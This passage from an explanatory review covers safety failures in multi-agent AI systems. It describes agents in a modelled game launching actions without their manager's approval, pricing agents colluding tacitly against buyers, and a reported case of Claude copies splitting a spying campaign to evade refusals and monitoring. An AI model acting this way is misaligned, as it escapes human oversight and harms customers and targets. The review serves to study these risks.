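About 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage disappeared. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but doesn't prove that it caused the gap. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements, so differences between arrangements are causal. But the agents chose whether to test and fix their programs, and a team that tested its program may have been more careful in other ways too.

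The explanation works less well for the news task. Teams there also took less responsibility than single agents, but the same kind of comparison removed only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, and that reduction could have been chance. Harm was also harder to notice, with an agent discovering it in an average of only 7 per cent of the basic team's runs, compared with 27 per cent in the sepsis task. The study doesn't establish what else accounts for most of the gap in the news task.

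A coder that keeps to its own part may be behaving well. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' files uninvited can do damage, as the fights over the programming language showed. But if all eight coders keep to their own parts, nobody checks the whole project.

### Giving someone the job

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, but none reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level. In one, reviewers had to approve each part before its coder could finish. The researchers tried this with a separate reviewer for each coder, with coders reviewing each other, and with the manager reviewing everybody, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. They also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and requiring coders to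 report safety concerns to the manager.

A group chat helped some models much more than others. In the sepsis task, it recovered 54 of the roughly 59 points that Mythos Preview's teams had lost, but it didn't help Opus 4.6's teams.

The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and made one of the eight coders the safety lead. The lead had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal, and could change any coder's files to do so. In the sepsis task, teams with both changes did about as well as single agents, or better, with nearly every model. In the news task, these teams came within a few points of single agents, except with Opus 4.6, where they were still 8 points behind.

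The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. A lead makes the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it finds. The document hardly changed how often teams tested or found problems, and almost all of its benefit remained when comparing similar runs. The researchers infer that the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

One agent with the knowledge and authority to act therefore achieved more than eight agents that shared the responsibility. By Shah and colleagues' test, much of the harm in the sepsis task wasn't structural, because changing one agent's instructions would have prevented it. Appointing a lead is also easier here than among agents with different users, because a single principal can do it without asking anyone to give way.

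In the consultancy tasks, an independent ethics lead played the same role. It had authority over the team and was outside the normal chain of command. With Opus 4.1, adding this lead was enough to raise the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's. All of these results come from Claude models, and the researchers leave testing the remedies on other models to future work.

### Why measure teams against a single agent?

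Calling the team's lower safety score a failure assumes that the single agent made the better choice. Srinivasan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the single agent shows how a fully informed and aligned decision-maker would handle the conflict between the goals. But the principal asked for low costs as well as safety, without saying which mattered more. A team that misses more sepsis cases usually spends less, so it comes closer to one of those goals.

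In the sepsis task, the single agent's caution is easy to defend. Treating all 100 patients would cost $350,000 more than discharging them all and would save 28 lives, at $12,500 each. Most hospitals would consider that cheap. But treating everyone would also cost four times the limit the principal set, and a hospital with a fixed budget might have to cut other care to pay for it. In Shen and colleagues' version of the task, single agents running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that treated everyone by default, which is safe for the patients in the test but requires no skill at telling who is ill.

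An agent that wanted to do what its principal intended would point out that the goals conflicted and ask which took priority. The safety score doesn't record whether any agent did this, so it can't show whether the single agent was better aligned in that sense or just more cautious.

The comparison is useful even if the single agent was wrong. It shows that dividing the work changed how many patients went untreated, although nobody had decided that saving money should matter more. A hospital that had tested one agent and was satisfied with how it balanced treating patients against saving money would have got a different balance from a team of the same agents.

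To check that the remedies didn't work merely by mentioning safety, the researchers also tested a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for the system's safety. They counted a remedy as successful if it brought the team's behavior between that of this agent and the ordinary one. This is fairer than comparing the team only with the ordinary agent, because the remedies told the team a great deal about safety.

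### Harmless parts, harmful whole

A team of agents can do things that none of its members can, even if every member does its job well. Spera (2026) proves this formally in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which treats an agent as a set of capabilities, with rules for how some capabilities make others possible. An agent is safe if it can't reach any capability on a forbidden list, however it combines the ones it has.

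The proof uses only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that having both *u*₁ and *u*₂ makes *f* possible. One agent has *u*₁ and the other has *u*₂. Each agent is safe because it can't reach *f* alone, but the pair isn't safe because together they can. For example, *u*₁ might be reading a company's customer records and *u*₂ sending messages outside the company. Neither agent can leak the records alone, but they can do it together if they're able to pass information to each other.

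Spera calls the example "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new. Computer security experts have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. The proof rules out a general guarantee that a system is safe because each of its parts is, which matters for safety arguments that rest on testing the parts. The problem can arise only where a capability depends on several others at once. Spera found such dependencies in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded sequences in which AI systems used several tools. Those sequences were not necessarily dangerous, since booking a trip also depends on several capabilities at once.

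The proof also suggests that a developer could check a group of agents by listing the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. The group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of them. The list may be very long, though, and the check can't find a danger that nobody has thought of.

Two loyal agents that could leak the customer records together may never do it. The danger is greater when somebody wants the harm and can divide it into harmless-looking tasks. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers had Claude break a spying campaign into such tasks and hand them to other copies of Claude. The attack got past both the refusals and the monitoring that should have stopped it.

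In 2026, OpenAI agents used a hidden message board to coordinate a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson points out that the agents were probably already misbehaving before they found each other, so these incidents provide little evidence about teams of aligned agents.

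### Agents that would each wait for permission

A group can also lack a good quality that all its members have. One such quality is *corrigibility*, which means letting people oversee, correct and shut down the agent. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that would each wait for a person's approval when working alone may not wait when working together, even if they all have the same goal.

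They build on an earlier model with one agent and one person. The agent can act, wait for the person's approval, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much good the action would do, but the person does. If the person always decided correctly, waiting would be at least as good as acting, because the person would approve a good action and stop a bad one. Real people make mistakes, so the agent has to weigh its own uncertainty against theirs. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent will wait if

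|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The agent waits if it is unsure enough about the action and the person is reliable enough. It acts without permission if μ is above an upper limit, and switches itself off if μ is below a negative limit.

In the main example, two agents at the same company each run an advertising campaign. A marketing manager can approve or stop either campaign, but an agent can also launch its campaign without asking. Both agents want to maximise the company's profit. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ = 1 in each case. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the profit is 40 per cent of what the first would have earned alone plus 60 per cent of what the second would have. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly, with β = 1.

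With these numbers, an agent working alone waits if μ is no more than 0.5. Both agents have a μ just under this limit, so each would wait if the other had switched itself off. The next table shows each agent's estimate of the profit when neither has switched itself off, with the first agent's estimate listed first. Neither agent would gain by switching itself off, so the table leaves that option out.

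| | Second launches | Second waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, the first can raise its estimate of the result from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission. Once it does, the second can raise its own estimate from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Both then ignore the manager, although each estimates that the result would have been better if both had waited. Each launches to stop the manager from running only the other campaign, which it believes would lose money.

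The formula shows why the first agent chooses differently when there is a second agent. If the second campaign is going ahead anyway, launching the first changes the profit by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this change to be 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48), or about 0.38. That is less than the 0.48 it expected when working alone, but the variance (σ²) falls much further, from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16. The expected change is now above the limit, so the agent no longer waits.

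This wouldn't happen if the profits of the two campaigns simply added up. Each agent's contribution would then be the same whatever the other did, and Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents that would wait alone would also wait together. But a small departure from adding up can be enough to cause the failure. An agent that expects its own campaign to earn 0.40 will wait when it works alone. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects to contribute 0.55 once the other launches, so it stops waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure with many other ways of combining profits.

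The agents in the model choose at the same time and can't talk. They know they disagree about the campaigns, but neither changes its mind because of this. Two real agents at the same company could compare their evidence, and if they came to agree, the second campaign might no longer look like a threat to the first. Agrawal and colleagues leave communication and learning to future research.

The company could also stop the agents from launching campaigns without approval, whether or not they preferred to wait. This is harder when the agents answer to different people. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose agents respond to cyberattacks. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both agents wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent should therefore do whatever it expects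 the other to do. Neither country can take away the other agent's power to act, so each has to rely on the other's restraint.

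## What goes wrong when many agents act alike?

The agents in most of those teams were copies of one model. Strangers' agents are often copies of one model too, because millions of people use the same few assistants. A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to the text it receives. Copies that receive the same text assign the same probabilities, so if one reply is much more likely than the others, nearly every copy will give it. Models from different companies may also make similar choices, because they learn from much of the same writing.

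Anthropic repeatedly saw agents act alike in the series of experiments that included the fight over a programming language. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate working version of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents that had to build something impressive mostly chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned each other about.

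Acting alike causes problems when agents all want something scarce, though it is harmless when two stories merely get the same title. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system that could handle only limited traffic. An agent whose job is turned away has good reason to ask again, and asking more often than the others improves its chances. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they set up background programs that asked about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

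### How shared errors add up

Suppose a thousand people each have an agent that makes a serious mistake on one day in a hundred. The agents will make ten mistakes a day on average, whether or not they resemble each other. If the mistakes are independent, the daily number stays fairly close to ten and exceeds 30 less than once in a million days. If all the agents make the same mistake on the same day, 99 days pass without trouble and on the hundredth all thousand agents fail. An office that can correct 30 mistakes a day would easily handle the independent mistakes, but not a thousand at once. When many systems fail at the same time in the same way because they share a model, data or surroundings, it is called *correlated failure*.

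Shared errors also weaken checking. If two agents each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, both miss only 1 per cent. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10 per cent, and the second agent adds nothing. For cases in between, let *p* be the chance that each agent fails and φ the correlation between their failures, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. Then

chance that both fail = p² + φ × p(1 − p).

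If two agents each miss 10 per cent of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then 5.5 per cent of errors will get past both, compared with 1 per cent if the agents were independent.

The correlation between real agents can be much higher than that. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents thousands of tasks and used a program to check whether each agent followed fixed rules. When both ran on the same model, one failed 39.4 per cent of the tasks and the other 37.2 per cent. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed the same task 14.6 per cent of the time, but they did so 36.3 per cent of the time, which gives a φ of 0.92. In this test the first agent handed its work to the second, so the first agent's mistakes could have caused some of the second's failures. But agents that never saw each other's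 work also failed together.

Using a different model for one of the agents reduced the overlap in failures but didn't eliminate it. With models from two companies, both agents failed at 33 per cent of the tasks, compared with the 14 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Some tasks are probably hard for any model of this kind. Pairs of different models showed no consistent difference in overlap between those from the same company and those from different companies.

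### Nine agents and two servers

Agents can also fail as a group when none of them has made a mistake. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to run on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but an outdated status report still showed it as down. In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. Each agent learned that A had just completed a job, which showed it was working again. The agents couldn't see each other's choices or send messages.

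Server A could run six jobs and server B two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If all nine agents choose server A because it is larger, they complete six jobs and B stands idle. Seven agents on A and two on B would complete eight. If the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has only a six in nine chance of completing its job there, but would be certain to complete it on B.

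With four of the five models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all or nearly all the agents chose A, and the groups completed about six jobs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite mistake, sending about two thirds of its requests to the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing didn't solve the problem.

The loss occurred because the agents had no reason to choose differently from each other, not because they were selfish. An agent that moved from A to B would have improved its own chances. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that nine self-interested agents that knew all the numbers would each choose A with a probability of 0.81 and complete 7.29 jobs on average. The best possible average for agents that choose independently with the same probabilities is only slightly higher, at 7.40.

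To test this, the researchers gave agents a random number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
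| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of similarity. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers and showed each number to nine agents, so the agents received the same set of instructions overall. They also chose A about equally often. With Sol, 160 of 216 agents chose A when their group shared a number, and 158 did when it didn't. Only the grouping of agents differed, and this raised Sol's average by more than two jobs.

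Sol seems to have used the number as a rule for choosing. In a related test, none of its agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while two thirds of those with a higher number did. That explains how sharing a number could be worse than having none. In seven of the 24 groups that shared one, most of the agents chose B, and the group completed only two to four jobs.

Haiku's agents ignored the numbers and Luna's almost did, so giving agents different information helps only if they act on it. Choosing alike is not always harmful. When only six jobs were left, all of Haiku's agents still chose A, which had room for them all.

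More information sometimes made the crowding worse. In a version without a breakdown, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In every group, all 16 first chose server A, the ten it rejected all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

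### When sellers' agents don't compete

On the servers, the agents needed to choose differently from each other, but in other situations similarity might help them cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe how an agent facing a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma might reason that the copy will make the same choice, so it should cooperate. Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly and could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. In a market, though, customers depend on sellers not cooperating.

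Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose two shops buy an item for £10 and a hundred customers want one. If both charge £20, each sells 50 and makes a £500 profit. If one drops its price to £19, it sells all hundred and makes £900, while the other makes nothing. The undercutting then continues, as in the traveller's dilemma, until the price is close to £10. But shops that compete every day can see that a cut today will lead to another tomorrow, so both may leave the price at £20. This is *explicit collusion* if they agree to it and *tacit collusion* if they do it without communicating.

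Anthropic put between three and eight agents in this game, all with a wholesale price of 10 and each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every means of direct communication, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because competition also pushes sellers of the same product towards the same price. Telling the two apart requires knowing how far the price was above the competitive one, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

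This may be what each seller's principal wants. If a shopkeeper asks for the highest long-run profit, an agent that foresees a price war and avoids it serves the shopkeeper well, but buyers pay higher prices. Making the agent more loyal to the shopkeeper won't help the buyers. As with the two cars, one seller could often end the harm alone, but its agent would have to give up profit that its owner wanted.

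Evidence that software can learn to do this predates language-model agents. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs set prices using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for learning which action works best in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually raised them again. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them, which limits their use in practice.

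Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that agents running on language models quickly reached high prices by themselves, without that training. The agents kept prices high partly to avoid price wars, and small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Stations without local competitors gained nothing from adopting the software. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it, and PYMNTS puts the rise at roughly 28 per cent where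 both stations in a pair had done so. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should have gained too if it had simply found better prices.

Other results show that high prices aren't inevitable. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds evidence that prices might be lower when algorithms also set the sellers' advertising bids. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested conventional learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller makes every sale, and most ended up near the competitive price. In the same market, language-model agents kept prices high when they saw their rival's full price history and set a new price every round. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds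 moved towards competition. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss how prices depend on the information agents see and how often they update their pricing.

Prices can also rise when people write their own pricing rules. In an experiment by Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, participants built simple pricing algorithms on a dashboard. The researchers added features that commercial tools often have, such as warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies or advice from a language model. Most of these features raised prices.

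### The Flash Crash

Automated systems can also drive a price to a level none of their owners wants. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon repeatedly raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. The flash crash of May 2010 was a similar case on a much larger scale.

American share indices fell by 9 per cent that afternoon, and more than a trillion dollars of value disappeared within half an hour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* The market soon recovered most of the loss. The two American market regulators traced the start of the crash to one investor, who was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that each minute the investor's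 program sold an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of the price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their own holdings by only about 200, according to the official report as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program counted all trading as volume, including these resales. If 27,000 contracts were traded in one minute, it would sell about 2,430 in the next, even if there were almost no new buyers. Other traders then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

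The programs seem to have behaved much as usual. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading records from the day of the crash with those of the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. The programs belonged to competing firms and weren't copies of one model, but they were all responding to the same market.

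The causes are still in dispute. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and pointed out that bad economic news from Europe had already made buyers scarce. Themis Trading, a stockbroker, quotes a study by a Professor Menkveld that describes the crash as "the product of agent interaction". Others blame a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao. Almost six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* treated the question as open. If the large sale was the decisive cause, a price limit in one program might have prevented the crash, and the harm wasn't structural in the strict sense. But another large order could have had the same effect on another day when traders were nervous if Menkveld is right.

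### Will real agents be different enough?

Anthropic concedes that real-world agents will vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

Some differences between agents clearly weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had sellers' agents compete over many rounds, and made them patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

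| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller even raised prices, though adding a fourth and fifth lowered them.

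Mixing models from different companies has less predictable effects. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market and measured how much of a monopoly's extra profit they captured. When all four used the same model, they captured 79 per cent with Claude, 72 per cent with Gemini and 24 per cent with DeepSeek. With GPT they captured nothing, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted so high that many people stopped buying. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together captured 92 per cent, more than either model did alone. With one seller from each company, the figure fell to 2 per cent. This result is the best support for the idea that diversity protects buyers, but it isn't conclusive, because Lee compared seven mixtures and a low figure in one of them could be due to chance. Lee also used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as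 possible, and stronger models may behave differently.

Prices can rise even when sellers don't act alike. WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (2026) reports research led by the economist Alexander MacKay on markets where one company adopts a fast pricing algorithm. A rival gains little by cutting its price if the algorithm will match the cut at once, so the rival may raise its price instead.

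The server experiment is another reason not to rely on a mixture of models. Four models from two companies nearly always chose server A, so a group of all four would probably have crowded onto it too. Different contexts may vary agents' choices more than different models do, as Sol's random numbers did, but only if the differences affect the choice. One user's agent may know about a wedding and another's about a tax return, but neither fact is a reason to prefer server B.

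## How can society be harmed when each AI system does what it was asked to do?

When agents crowd onto one server or keep prices high, people can usually see the damage and step in. Some researchers worry about harm that builds up over years and weakens people's ability to step in. One argument is that competition pushes companies and governments to give up safeguards they would rather keep. Another is that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and will serve them less if AI does that work instead. Both arguments are mainly about the future, though they draw on past events.

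### Safeguards that cost too much to keep

Suppose two wholesalers use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. At the first, a manager reads every contract before the agent signs it, which takes a day. The second lets its agent sign at once, and gets the best deals before the first has replied. If the first drops its check to keep up, the second loses its advantage, and no person at either company reads the contracts before they are signed.

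Competition will push organisations across an economy to drop human checks on AI only if those that hand it more decisions do better, the checks are costly enough to affect who succeeds, and no law or agreement makes everyone keep them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect handing decisions to AI to be profitable, because AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies, and companies can copy a system far more cheaply than they can train a person. Employing people also brings minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which have an equivalent for software.

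Competitive pressure can already weaken a safeguard, as it did when Uber engineers switched off their car's emergency brake. But it doesn't always. For example, the second wholesaler may sign a ruinous contract, or its insurer may insist on a human check. Critch acknowledges that companies have sometimes competed to raise safety standards, and that the pattern is likely to vary between industries. If careful companies kept their customers even where AI was cheap and capable, and no law held their rivals back, that would be good evidence against the argument.

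### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the best-known story of where such competition could lead. Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. It works so well that managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. Together they control materials, construction, utilities and factories, and can soon make almost anything without outside help. They replace nearly all their workers, who are paid generously to leave, and sell people many cheap goods.

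Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Courts see no harm, because they judge competition cases mostly by whether consumers are getting a good deal. By the time people realise the companies aren't protecting their long-term interests, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

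Critch tells the story in several versions, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow rich, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on who takes which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to keep one person away.

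The story illustrates a possibility, and Critch doesn't estimate how strong the competitive pressure would be. It also involves some misalignment, because the companies' real objectives are whatever training happened to leave in their software. A system that served its shareholders' interests would presumably not use up their oxygen.

Much of the story could still happen with aligned systems. For example, an automated chief executive might explain its plans to the board every week. If rival companies stopped holding such meetings and pulled ahead, the board might ignore the system's warnings and tell it to stop asking. It would then do what the directors asked, but they would know less and less about what the company was doing.

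Whether careful companies would really lose depends on what their care costs. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and each grows at a rate proportional to the share of its profits that it reinvests. One reinvests everything. The other spends 5 per cent on its human owners. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown by a factor of

10,000^0.95 ≈ 6,300.

The company is still 63 per cent as large as its rival, so looking after people has held it back only slightly. But if waiting for human approval halved its growth rate, it would have grown only 100-fold (10,000^0.5) while its rival grew 10,000-fold, and would be 1 per cent as large. On these assumptions, competition threatens people's control over companies much more than their share of what the companies produce, as long as the law protects that share.

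### Weapons at machine speed

A government can require all its wholesalers to keep a human check, but no authority can require the same of all governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed". If each side reasons this way, a rumour about the other's plans could be enough to make both start building these weapons.

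Political leaders already describe AI as a race. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Such a speech is evidence that governments are under pressure, but not that any has given up control of its weapons.

In what Critch calls a flash war, two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals, and each has set its system to retaliate automatically with everything it has. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that isn't happening and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people watch the screens, but the war still happens because they are under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. People can help prevent such a war only if they have the time and authority to question the system's report.

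The false alarm is a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, since the system doesn't know that it is wrong. Better detectors would make it less likely. Ending automatic retaliation would too, but a country that did this alone might fear looking easier to attack.

Leaders have an obvious reason not to let a machine start a war that would kill them. A system good enough to command an army should also be able to predict that its own orders might lead to disaster. But a government may trust a system in a crisis because it has done well at easier work. Governments can also limit weapons by agreement, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a case where rivals did so for a time.

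People may also lose control gradually. An officer may keep the formal right to reject targets but have to review hundreds a day, with twenty seconds to decide on each. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect such changes until they have already given up their authority. It also says that, even for military systems, researchers still need a formal framework that defines this kind of loss. Without one, it is hard to confirm or refute the concern. Useful indicators would be how often officers overrule the system and whether they have enough information to do so sensibly.

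### Institutions that need people

Companies and governments could drift away from people's interests even without such fierce competition. Kulveit and colleagues call this process *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also because institutions need them. For example, an employer who doesn't care about the staff still has to pay them enough to turn up. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

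Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and that pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people, and their wages let them decide what gets produced. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it may eventually do the new work too.

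Job figures are a poor early test of this prediction. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, but they collapse shortly before AI can do everything. So rising wages don't refute the prediction, and falling employment in a few occupations doesn't confirm it, since weavers lost their jobs to earlier machines too. A long fall in the share of national income that goes to workers would be better evidence for it. A steady share, even as AI became able to do most jobs, would cast serious doubt on it.

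The paper also suggests measuring how many major business decisions AI makes. This could reveal changes that don't show up in employment figures, because people can keep their jobs and still lose influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If teams are most efficient when the human mostly approves the assistant's suggestions, teams that work this way could take over important work even if the results fit people's values less well.

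### Taxes, soldiers and consent

States also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' need for people helped persuade rulers to provide schools and extend political rights.

Their best evidence about how a state behaves when it needs its people less comes from *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can use the outside income to keep the army and the elite loyal. If AI companies came to provide most of a country's tax revenue, its government might become similarly independent of its voters. Obedient AI police and soldiers would remove another restraint on the government, because human ones can refuse orders.

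Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them. Norway is only a partial test because it still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no country has yet been able to manage without all three.

AI may also be less able to replace officials than this argument requires. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a bureaucracy truly without humans. If they are right, governments will still depend on people who can object.

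### Ideas that no longer need a human audience

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to pass them on. A belief could do great harm, but one that ruined every community that held it would have few people left to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other.

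A pattern of behavior can pass from one AI model to another through public writing, as happened on a small scale with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In early 2023, the chatbot sometimes took on a moody and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out the same personality in models from other companies. The harm was small. People did much of the spreading, and the case does not show that the pattern could survive if they lost interest.

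People would also still choose what to watch and read. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that people harmed by addictive or hostile culture would be visibly worse off, and that others would copy people who were doing well. This correction has worked slowly for some harmful habits, and it could fail if AI-made culture changed faster than people could learn from each other's mistakes.

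### How one loss could speed up the next

A healthy institution can correct a failing one, as when a government regulates an industry, but the failing institution can also influence the healthy one. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies, which for decades used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers has a similar reason to lobby against limits on replacing them, and its profits pay for more lobbying.

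Even a good remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. People no longer need wages, but they now depend on a government that doesn't need their taxes. If it later cuts payments to its critics, they can't threaten to strike. The payments may still be the right policy, but they make honest elections and independent courts more important.

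Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less about the future. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss of influence as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining it. It adds that depending on AI doesn't have to lead to disempowerment, just as people depend on electricity without being controlled by it.

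### Would ownership protect people?

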